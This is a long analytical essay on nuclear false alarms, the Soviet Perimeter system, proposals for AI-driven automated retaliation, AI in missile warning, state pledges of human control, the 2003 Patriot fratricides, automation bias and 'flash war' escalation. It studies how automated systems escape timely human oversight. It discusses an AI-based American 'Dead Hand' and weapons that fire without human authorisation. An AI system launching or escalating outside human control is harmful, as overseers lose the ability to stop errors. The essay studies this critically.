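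Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre, reported the alarm as false. His crew had found no malfunction, but the satellite's images did not confirm a launch. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with five missiles, and he did not trust such a new system. *Physics Today* notes that ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. The satellite's reports came over several minutes, but the length of the whole incident is uncertain because few Soviet documents are available.

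The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup. This let it watch the American missile fields from two angles, so sunlight could not obscure both views at once.

### A research rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. It was bigger than any launched from the site before. Norway had given notice, but the message apparently never reached the Russian radar operators. Wright (2015) explains in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* that the rocket looked to the operators like an American Trident missile launched from a submarine, and that they could read its path as an attempt to blind Russian radar with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere.

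Russian warning officers tracked the rocket and saw that it was heading away from Russia. Most accounts collected in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) say this took minutes, though one Russian newspaper put the crisis at about half an hour. The decisive evidence came from continued radar tracking rather than a separate sensor. The satellites that the Cato Institute credits with reassuring Russian leaders could show at most that no missiles had left American silos. They could not see launches from submarines at sea.

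President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase" to consult his commanders. One former CIA official called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin and thinks it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later. Even if Yeltsin did open the briefcase, there is no account of him sending the preliminary command.

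### Judgement or redundancy

Many accounts credit human judgement, above all Petrov's, with preventing a nuclear war. Chatham House argues that the 1983 alarm could very easily have led to retaliation, because distrust was high and both arsenals were ready to launch. Hart and Goldwater likewise concluded that people had corrected the machines when they failed in June 1980.

Podvig accepts that Petrov made the right decision but thinks other officers would probably have recognised the alarm as false. The alarm had apparently gone up the chain of command automatically, as others did fairly regularly, and he finds no sign that the General Staff was preparing to act. In January 1978 a Soviet radar commander accidentally sent out training data showing a missile attack from China. The army command centre cancelled that alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody began the procedure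 for retaliation.

Podvig is more convincing about what would have happened in 1983, but people mattered in all four cases because someone had to compare the warning with other evidence. How much they had to rely on judgement depended on the error. Petrov's reasoning about five missiles would not have helped in November 1979, when the simulation showed the massive attack that officers expected. Independent sensors exposed that error. Brzezinski's reaction is also a reason not to trust the system too much, since he was ready to recommend retaliation while duty officers already doubted the data.

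Distrust of their equipment helped the Soviet operators. Podvig suggests that a more reliable system might be more dangerous when it failed, because its operators would be less likely to question it. Such trust would be a form of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. He adds that a call to NORAD might not resolve much if an AI system had produced the display and nobody there knew how it had done so.

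Neither side can say how likely war was. Even if each of these four alarms had carried a 50 percent chance of a nuclear launch, all four would have had a 1 in 16 chance of ending peacefully. A nuclear war would also have left far fewer people to study the alarm that led to it. The number of alarms is unknown too, because NORAD kept no records of false messages from its own equipment before June 1980. Its staff thought these messages occurred two or three times a year. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same errors could have been far more dangerous during a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. A RAND study found that the United States did not appear to consistently use any method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

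### Gaining time and needing less of it

Submarines did most to lower the pressure to launch quickly, because they let a government retaliate even if it loses its silos. But they can also shorten the other side's decision time. American submarines did this by patrolling within 15 minutes' missile flight of Russian targets. Russia kept more of its force on land, and Podvig saw little prospect of change.

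Washington and Moscow set up a direct hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between the leaders had taken hours. The hotline can make it quicker to check a warning if each leader believes the other. In 1988 the two governments also agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, including the launch site and the area of impact. Such notices prevent some false alarms, but only if they reach the radar crews, which did not happen with the 1995 rocket. Norway changed its notification procedure afterwards.

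Other measures achieved less. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to remove target data from their missiles, but either could restore it quickly. In 1998 they agreed to build a centre in Moscow for sharing warning data, but it had still not been built in 2006. Podvig thought that shared data might even cause alarm in a crisis, if one side reported a launch that the other had not seen.

Launch notices and sensor checks depend on knowing how a missile behaves. Its engine gives off a recognisable heat signal, and the missile follows a predictable arc after the engine stops, so radar operators can compare its path with the announced one and estimate where it will land. That estimate is harder to make for a hypersonic missile that manoeuvres in flight. Submarines protect a state whatever weapon the enemy uses first, as long as the enemy cannot find them. The hotline also works whatever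 the weapon's flight path, but the leaders using it need to know what their own forces have done.

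## Automated nuclear retaliation and AI in missile warning

Submarines can keep a state's nuclear weapons safe through a surprise attack, but their crews still need an order to fire. An attacker who killed the leaders and cut their communications in the first minutes might escape retaliation even though the weapons had survived. Leaders who fear this have a reason to launch on warning, while they still can. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand, to deal with this problem.

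### How Perimeter worked

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how the Soviet system worked. Someone first had to switch it on. It then monitored a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If the sensors registered one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

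On this account an official still made the last decision, which is why Schwartz and Horowitz call the system semi-autonomous. The official could in principle have refused, but he would have had strong evidence of a nuclear explosion and no superior to ask. Other descriptions leave him out. For example, *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) calls Perimeter an automated system for launching retaliation.

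It is also unclear what remains of Perimeter today. Schwartz and Horowitz write that it may still be active in some form, and Johnson mentions, without endorsing, media reports that it now uses AI. The original did not need AI because its conditions were a few fixed rules.

None of the false alarms of 1979 to 1995 would have satisfied those rules. In each case the equipment indicated incoming missiles, but nothing had exploded and the leaders could still be contacted. A single nuclear explosion near the command centres, from an accident or a stray weapon, would have been more likely to satisfy Perimeter's rules, because it could have set off the sensors and cut the link to the leaders at the same time.

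### Retaliation that nobody can prevent

If leaders trust an automatic system to retaliate even after their deaths, they lose little by waiting to see whether a doubtful warning is followed by an actual strike. Their opponent also gains less from a surprise attack on the leadership, because it can still expect severe retaliation. An automatic system can therefore slow a crisis, but only if enough weapons survive to retaliate with and the leaders believe the system will work.

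Schelling imagined a "little black box" that would retaliate with no person involved. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Schelling reasoned that the more automatic the box is, "the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions". An opponent may be tempted to test a government because its resolve could fail at the last moment, but has nothing to gain from testing a machine, provided the opponent knows that the machine exists and what will trigger it.

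An automatic retaliation system is dangerous because nobody can stop it after an error. In June 1980 American bomber crews started their engines on a false alarm and then shut them down, but a missile cannot be recalled after launch. If an automatic system had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of launching by mistake, the chance over 40 years would be about 4 percent. Such a system would reduce the overall danger only if leaders without it were more likely than that to launch in haste. Nobody knows either figure, and no government could measure the system's error rate by trial and error.

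Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that the states with the most reason to accept this risk are those that doubt their weapons would survive an attack. They add that a government that fears a coup may want to automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people can control them.

### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

In August 2019 two American defence writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, wrote in the online national security magazine War on the Rocks that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". Their article, "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'", is quoted in Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*. They worried that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could cripple the American command system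 before a president could respond.

Few specialists have supported automated nuclear retaliation. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, nearly all scholars, including those who are fairly optimistic about AI, see substantial risk in taking people out of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Critics worry that the system might fail, or that an intruder might disable it or set it off. There is also no body of data from real nuclear wars to train it on.

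Horowitz and colleagues, writing a few months after the proposal, separated the problems by type of software. Systems that follow rules written by people have worked for decades in autopilots and nuclear power plants, but they often perform badly in situations their designers did not foresee. Systems that learn from data have a further weakness, because an adversary can feed them false inputs that they misidentify with high confidence, or corrupt the data they learn from. Horowitz and colleagues judged that learning systems were not mature enough to run nuclear operations without human control. The software has improved greatly since 2019, but there are still few real cases for it to learn from.

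Lowther and McGiffin were right that surviving weapons are of little use without surviving commanders, but airborne command posts are an alternative to automating retaliation. The United States already had some so that someone able to give orders would survive an attack, and adding more would not create a device that could start a war by itself.

### Threats backed by a machine

Perimeter was defensive, since it promised retaliation for a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warned in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a state could also use automation for conquest. If a government invades a neighbour and threatens nuclear war against anyone who interferes, the threat is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite the government's own destruction. It becomes easier to believe if a computer will carry it out regardless. Strategists compare this to a game of chicken in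 which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car.

The two political scientists tested the idea in three survey experiments, reported in *Delegating Destruction*. Respondents read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of NATO using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, Russian AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

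In the first experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz stated explicitly that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. They dropped that sentence from the other two because a real system might include an override. Members of the public each read one version, but the British Members of Parliament (MPs) in the third experiment read both, in random order, because there were too few of them to split into groups.

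| Effect of the automated threat, compared with the ordinary one | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060 people) | MPs, October 2024 (117 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes | 12.3 points higher | higher | no significant difference (about 39% for both) |
| Support for intervening | lower | no significant difference | about 9 points lower |
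| Expected chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon by mistake | over 13 points higher | higher | no significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20 percent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed intervening, against 10.9 percent of the others. Even so, between 42 and 47 percent supported intervening, depending on the version. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected the automated threat to harm Russia in the longer run by making Britons more willing to spend on defence and keep their own nuclear weapons, but they found no such effect.

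MPs thought a nuclear attack equally likely whether or not the threat was automated, yet they were more willing to back down when it was. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought that pointing to something unprecedented would make it easier to justify their decision to voters. Only the first experiment found both that automated threats were more credible and that they made people more willing to back down, though the magazine article summarises the study as finding both.

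The researchers controlled which threat people read about, or in what order, so the differences in the answers probably come from the threats themselves. This makes the results good evidence of how people react to the idea of an automated threat, but much weaker evidence of how a prime minister would react in a crisis, with advisers, secret intelligence, allies to consult and a real chance of being killed. Few MPs are experts on nuclear weapons, and none of those surveyed faced any consequences for their answers.

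Respondents in the experiments also knew that the system was on, whereas a real government would have to decide whether Russia was bluffing. That uncertainty would probably matter most. A survey of people receiving a threat also cannot show whether any leader would give up control to make one.

The system in the scenario is more prone to accidents than Perimeter because it fires on a report from warning sensors, before any nuclear explosion and while the leaders are still alive to be consulted. A false report like those of 1979 or 1983 could start a war if nobody had the time or the means to override the system.

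### What AI could add to missile warning

States can use AI to detect an attack without letting it respond to one. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several such projects and proposals. In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false tracks by judging from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat signal of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or search a sensor's readings for patterns that suggest a fault. The Pentagon also plans to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data so software can find connections that analysts might miss.

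Some of these tools might have helped in past false alarms. A fault detector could have flagged the absurd missile counts that a faulty chip produced in June 1980. Software that compared heat signals might have rejected the sunlight that misled the Soviet satellite in 1983, but only if its training data had included sunlight at that angle. In 1995, however, a system trained on known missiles might have made the radar crews more certain that the Norwegian rocket was a Trident.

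AI could give leaders more time to decide by recognising an attack sooner and by getting their orders to the crews faster, which would let them decide closer to impact. It could also shorten the time needed to check a warning. In the formula for catching an error before the deadline, halving the average checking time squares the chance of missing the error. For missiles launched from submarines, that chance is about 40 percent, based on estimates by Barrett and colleagues, and checking twice as fast would reduce it to about 16 percent.

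Johnson doubts that leaders would keep the time they gained, because the same tools also speed up the fighting. A general who can find targets in minutes will want decisions made just as quickly. If so, whether AI slows or speeds up a nuclear decision would depend on where a state installs it and what its opponent installs in response.

### Why an alarm is probably false

Even a very good warning system produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, or about one attack in 274 years, and a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks but raises one false alarm every 1,000 days. Over 100,000 days it will produce, on average, 0.99 true alarms and about 100 false ones. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore 0.99 divided by 100.99, or about 1 percent.

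The figures are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which improvements would help.

| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The system detects every attack | 1% |
| False alarms are 10 times rarer | 9% |
| False alarms are 100 times rarer | 50% |
| A second, independent sensor also reports an attack (it detects 99% of attacks and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms) | 49% |
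| The daily chance of attack rises to 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

Better detection of real attacks makes almost no difference to how much officers should trust an alarm. Adding a second sensor helps about as much as making false alarms a hundred times rarer, but only if the two sensors make different mistakes, as satellites and radars do. If one program interprets both and misreads both for the same reason, the chance of a real attack stays near 1 percent even though the screen shows two confirmations. Combining data is one of the most attractive uses of AI in missile warning, but it could in this way weaken the check that exposed earlier errors. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, has warned that combined data "may create false confidence" among leaders.

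Officers would also find automation bias harder to resist if false alarms were rarer. With one false alarm every 100,000 days, an officer would probably never see one in their career, yet by these figures half of the system's alarms would still be false.

The last row of the table describes a crisis, in which the same alarm from the same equipment is as likely to be real as false. How much the daily chance of an attack has risen is a political judgement. Agahi points out that AI may be good at detecting a launch but still lack the context to tell whether it is a threat.

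### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026), a study of how language models answer questions about nuclear policy, lists the seven as the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan.

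Governments' promises of human control over nuclear weapons differ in what they cover. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball 2026), a speech by the director of the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, quotes several of them. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, which includes the information that leads up to a decision, at least where it is critical. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which covers only the decision itself.

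In January 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz wrote that Russia had still made no such pledge. In May, in a report for the conference that reviews the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia declared that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". In its report for the same conference, the United States promised to keep a person "in the loop" in all cases, for both informing and executing the president's decisions.

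The same governments have resisted putting the principle into a United Nations text. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23) demands that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, although the resolution is not legally binding. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

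Russia thought it premature to discuss the subject in the Assembly before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. The United States, Britain and France complained that the text left out the possible benefits of AI in command systems. None of these objections was to human control as such. The United States had changed its position on a companion resolution about military AI in general, having supported a similar text in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation now saw a risk of "centralized control over a critical technology".

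In the latest appeal, made at a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports that the nuclear powers stayed away from the conference.

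### What the promises leave out

A state can keep all these promises and still let AI shape a nuclear decision. A decision-support system gathers or sorts information or recommends options, and a person then decides. Kimball describes a president with a few minutes to respond to an attack, choosing from a menu of targets that an algorithm has just drawn up. The president has the control that the Biden-Xi statement requires, but there may be no time for anyone to notice what the menu omits.

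The American and British wording about "informing" decisions does not clearly rule this out, because it does not say how much human involvement is enough or which actions count as critical. An analyst who approves a machine's summary without seeing the raw data is involved in some sense.

Military use of AI has moved closer to nuclear decisions. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues thought cautious government bureaucracies were unlikely to be among the first to adopt learning systems for anything as risky as nuclear operations. In March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission, where they help analyse large streams of data. No pledge prohibits this kind of decision support.

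The promises also barely cover conventional forces. The Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, and Kimball warns that an opponent's cyberattack on the conventional part could then look like an attack on the nuclear part. People might keep full control of nuclear weapons and still escalate because of what software had done elsewhere.

Outsiders would find it very hard to verify what role AI plays in a nuclear command system, because satellites cannot show whether a program recommends, filters or decides. RSIS notes that states have not agreed on what human control means or what qualifies as oversight, and that they are reluctant to disclose anything about their nuclear command systems. Secrecy helps protect these systems, because an opponent who knew how one worked would know how to attack it.

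Kimball proposes that nuclear states keep AI used in warning physically disconnected from launch authority, not use AI to choose nuclear targets, and report regularly to a standing group of experts. A physical gap would be easier to inspect than software. But inspectors would need access to some of a state's most secret sites, and the state's engineers could reconnect the two systems after the inspectors left.

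## The 2003 Patriot shootings, the 2010 stock-market crash and the idea of a flash war

Promises of human control depend on a person being able to see when a machine is wrong and stop it in time. Operators of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system failed to do this in Iraq in 2003. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, too quickly for anyone supervising the market to work out what was happening. Both cases appear in arguments about flash wars, although neither involved modern AI or two enemies facing each other.

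### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot uses ground radars, computers and missile launchers to shoot down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by the Army psychologist Hawley, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies objects, but an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war the Army could accept a high risk of hitting the wrong object. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, so when the Army introduced it in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews first faced ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to work through every step of an interception. Despite anecdotal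 reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came out of the war confident in the automatic mode. Hawley warned against this confidence in a 1992 paper, but the Army went on to cut its crews' training and experience.

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot battery's radar display had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. Patriot sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without any warning in the cockpit.

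The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The computer's criteria were also very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture, which might have shown that the Tornado was friendly.

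Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, but the ministry describes a crew that decided to fire. The difference may have mattered little to a crew that had a minute to act and was trained to trust the screen. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

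Commanders then left the batteries in automatic mode but, as an added safeguard, kept the launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until someone had checked again. On 2 April a battery near Karbala reported an incoming missile, and seconds later another battery, closer to the front, reported it too. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made operators at both batteries and the command centre "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The supposed missile was a US Navy F/A-18, and its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

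According to Central Command, the command centre ordered the launch. In Hawley's account, the officer in charge only said, "Bring your launchers to ready", because he wanted to prepare to fire. He had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley also says that the missile on the radar was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference, and that the interceptor's seeker found no missile and locked on to the jet. His version at least explains how anyone could have mistaken an aircraft for a much faster missile, which Central Command's summary did not. On either account, agreement between two radars of the same type was much weaker evidence than agreement between a satellite and a radar.

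The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, nevertheless judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Crews fired at all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas and almost certainly stopped every one. But two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions in the same 30 days, so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. In a third incident, an American aircrew mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it. The board concluded that largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and it recommended more control by operators. An Army briefing had already advised crews to operate the system manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

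The Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, ended the shootings. After the second loss it forbade the batteries to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain approval, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war, though luckily no more Iraqi missiles came.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily, can persist when other evidence contradicts the machine. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) distinguish errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, when a person follows a machine's wrong advice. They class the Patriot case as an error of commission.

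Even a reliable machine can cause this. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites an experiment in which people monitored a task with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events it didn't report, and followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

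Operators also struggle to stay vigilant. An Army general summed up a Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After hours of watching a screen, an operator may not work out what is happening in time to intervene usefully. For about 20 years the Pentagon required "positive human control" of such systems without clearly defining it. Hawley writes that developers and users said they met the requirement even if it meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

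Hawley thought it unfair that an Army board wanted to reprimand the officer in the F/A-18 case, since the crews had done what the Army taught them. Kahn and colleagues likewise treat the Patriot shootings as an organisational failure. They contrast the Army with the US Navy, whose procedures for the AEGIS combat system favour human judgement over automation. But they also discuss an AEGIS case in which distrust of the automation did harm, so favouring human judgement does not guarantee a good outcome. Training can evidently raise or lower people's trust in a system, but it is much harder to make them trust it exactly as much as is warranted.

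### The market crash of 6 May 2010

Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash together. Their staff published the final findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

The 2010 crash began in the market for E-Minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. An investor wanted to sell 75,000 of them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reproduces the findings' summary, values the sale at $4.1 billion. The investor used a program to sell the contracts, though it could have arranged a single large sale or had a person manage the selling. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program set the number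 of contracts it offered at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

This rule treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep them. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders pushed the volume to 50,000, it would try to sell 4,500, even if no new buyer had appeared.

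FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2.32 and 2.45 p.m. In those minutes, all longer-term investors together sold about 80,000 contracts and bought only about 50,000, so other traders had to absorb the remaining 30,000. Buyers were also withdrawing from shares, and standing offers to buy a large fund that tracks the same index fell to a quarter of their morning level. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down more than 9 percent and about $1 trillion in market value had been lost, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*.

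At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, selling pressure was lower and buying interest higher, and the E-Mini began to recover, followed by the fund. The investor's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause had given traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, and that this led to the recovery. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the official timings support its account. Five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to understand a crash, so the pause probably worked mostly by interrupting the programs' reactions to one another. Until then, human investors had made the fall worse by selling in alarm.

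The SEC then approved similar pauses, known as circuit breakers, for individual shares. If a share moved 10 percent within five minutes, every American exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes, according to CNNMoney (2010).

### The argument for a flash war

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, apply the idea of this kind of runaway reaction to weapons that choose and attack targets without further human action. The defence analyst Paul Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz have also developed this argument.

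1. In a fight between automated forces, the faster side has an advantage.
2. Each government fears that its rival will be faster, so it is reluctant to keep a person in every decision.
3. With people out of the way, the two sides' software reacts directly to each other.
4. Nobody can predict the result, because neither side can test its software against the enemy's.

A false signal or a malfunction could therefore turn a crisis into a war, or a limited war into a bigger one, before anyone could stop it. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of drones facing each other at close range in a severe crisis. The software would have a split second to react to signs of an attack, because waiting could mean losing the swarm, and it might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame.

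An autonomous drone can act faster than a remotely controlled one because it does not have to wait for a signal from its operator. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, said in 2016 that the United States would not let machines decide to kill, except against things too fast for humans to react to, but he admitted that a rival might be less scrupulous. He asked what would happen if competitors built "Terminators" whose decisions were "bad, but they're faster". The interviewer Luisa Rodriguez quotes this question in her introduction to a conversation with Scharre.

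According to GovAI's summary, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, Horowitz's 2019 article "When Speed Kills" concentrates on the same two features, faster operations and less human control. In NTI's *Risky Business*, he adds that fighting at machine speed can bring either victory or defeat sooner. A government that expects to lose within hours if its enemy moves first has a stronger incentive to strike first, even if its own software always works without error.

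Altmann and Sauer's simplest example of unpredictable interaction is the price of a biology textbook on Amazon, which reached $23.7 million in April 2011 because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. If one program always charged 1 percent less than its rival and the other always charged 25 percent more, either would look sensible when its owner tested it alone. But together they would raise the price by about 24 percent each round, and a $50 book would pass $1 million after 47 rounds.

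The same arithmetic applies to weapons. Suppose one state's drones answer every attack with one 10 percent weaker, and the other state's drones answer with one 25 percent stronger. Each round multiplies the violence by 0.9 × 1.25, or 1.125, and after 20 rounds the attacks are about ten times as strong. If the second state had chosen 10 percent instead of 25, the multiplier would be 0.99 and the fight would slowly die down. The first state programmed restraint in both cases, but whether the fight escalated depended on the second state's setting, which the first state did not know.

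Greater speed allows more rounds to take place before a person looks, though the multiplier stays the same. Leaders have almost three weeks before the violence has grown tenfold at one round a day, but only 20 seconds at one round a second. Real forces run out of ammunition and do not respond in fixed proportions, so the numbers only illustrate how a harmless rule can become dangerous when it interacts with another.

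Failures like these do not require AI that learns. The trading programs of 2010 followed simple rules, and Patriot's automatic mode was decades old. Altmann and Sauer suggest that systems which adapt during use would be even harder to predict. This is plausible, but neither of their market examples shows it. Other fast weapons also put pressure on leaders, but Horowitz thinks AI differs because it combines speed with the temptation to hand judgement to a machine people trust too much. Patriot crews already faced that combination in 2003, so what AI changes is the number of decisions the combination could affect.

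### Enemies have no stock exchange

The market recovered partly because one company could stop all E-Mini trading at once. Traders had accepted its rules in advance, and pausing put none of them at a disadvantage because their competitors had to pause too. Exchanges can also cancel trades made at absurd prices. During the Patriot shootings, an Air Force command could likewise order every battery to hold its fire. Altmann and Sauer point out that states have no authority above them to enforce common rules, and no one can undo a missile strike.

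The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes treaties that would require every military AI system to include a circuit breaker. The breaker would pause attacks, but not surveillance, when a measure of escalation rose too fast. That measure would be based on factors such as the number of combatants and the variety of weapons. The centre concedes that an aggressor might reach its goals without tripping the breaker.

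A worse problem is that each state would have to trust its enemy's software to pause too. If only one side pauses, it may lose its forces in those five seconds. Nobody could check this beforehand, because autonomy may depend only on a checkbox on a screen, as Altmann and Sauer observe, and engineers could change the software back minutes after an inspection.

In other respects, the comparison makes war look too much like a market. Trading programs affect one another through prices all day, whereas armed forces first have to come within reach of each other, and governments can keep them apart. Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement among the leading powers to keep swarms apart, or to put nuclear weapons off limits to them, though they doubt that states would accept the loss of capability. They also say that the spiral would not arise against an opponent without autonomous weapons. The 2010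 crash is good evidence that automated systems can drive each other to results nobody wanted, but it can't be used to estimate how often military systems would do so.

### Flight time and patience

Weapons still have to travel, so faster decisions remove only part of the time an attack takes. If a leader takes five minutes to order a strike with missiles that fly for 30, software that decided in one second would cut the total from 35 minutes to about 30. But two groups of drones a kilometre apart, each flying towards the other at 50 metres a second, would meet in 10 seconds, so five minutes of thought would be far too long. Faster decisions therefore matter most in fights at close range, with lasers, or between computer networks, where attacks take little time to arrive.

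Nuclear war is mostly different, because a state with missiles on submarines gains little by retaliating a few minutes earlier and loses the chance to check the warning against another sensor. During the false alarms of the Cold War, officers used the minutes before the missiles would have landed to compare sources. Automation would remove that time only if a government chose to give it up.

Some supporters of autonomous weapons go further and argue that machines could be more patient than soldiers. A drone has no instinct for self-preservation, so its designers could have it hold its fire until an attack was certain. If it were destroyed, its owner would lose money rather than lives. This would remove some of the pressure to shoot first, but only if commanders regarded the drones as expendable. They would not see a swarm that way if it protected a fleet or if their state needed it to win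 the next hour of fighting. Cheap machines can also make leaders bolder. Altmann and Sauer argue that unmanned weapons lower the political risk of using force, and mention war games that support this.

### Horowitz's three stages of trust

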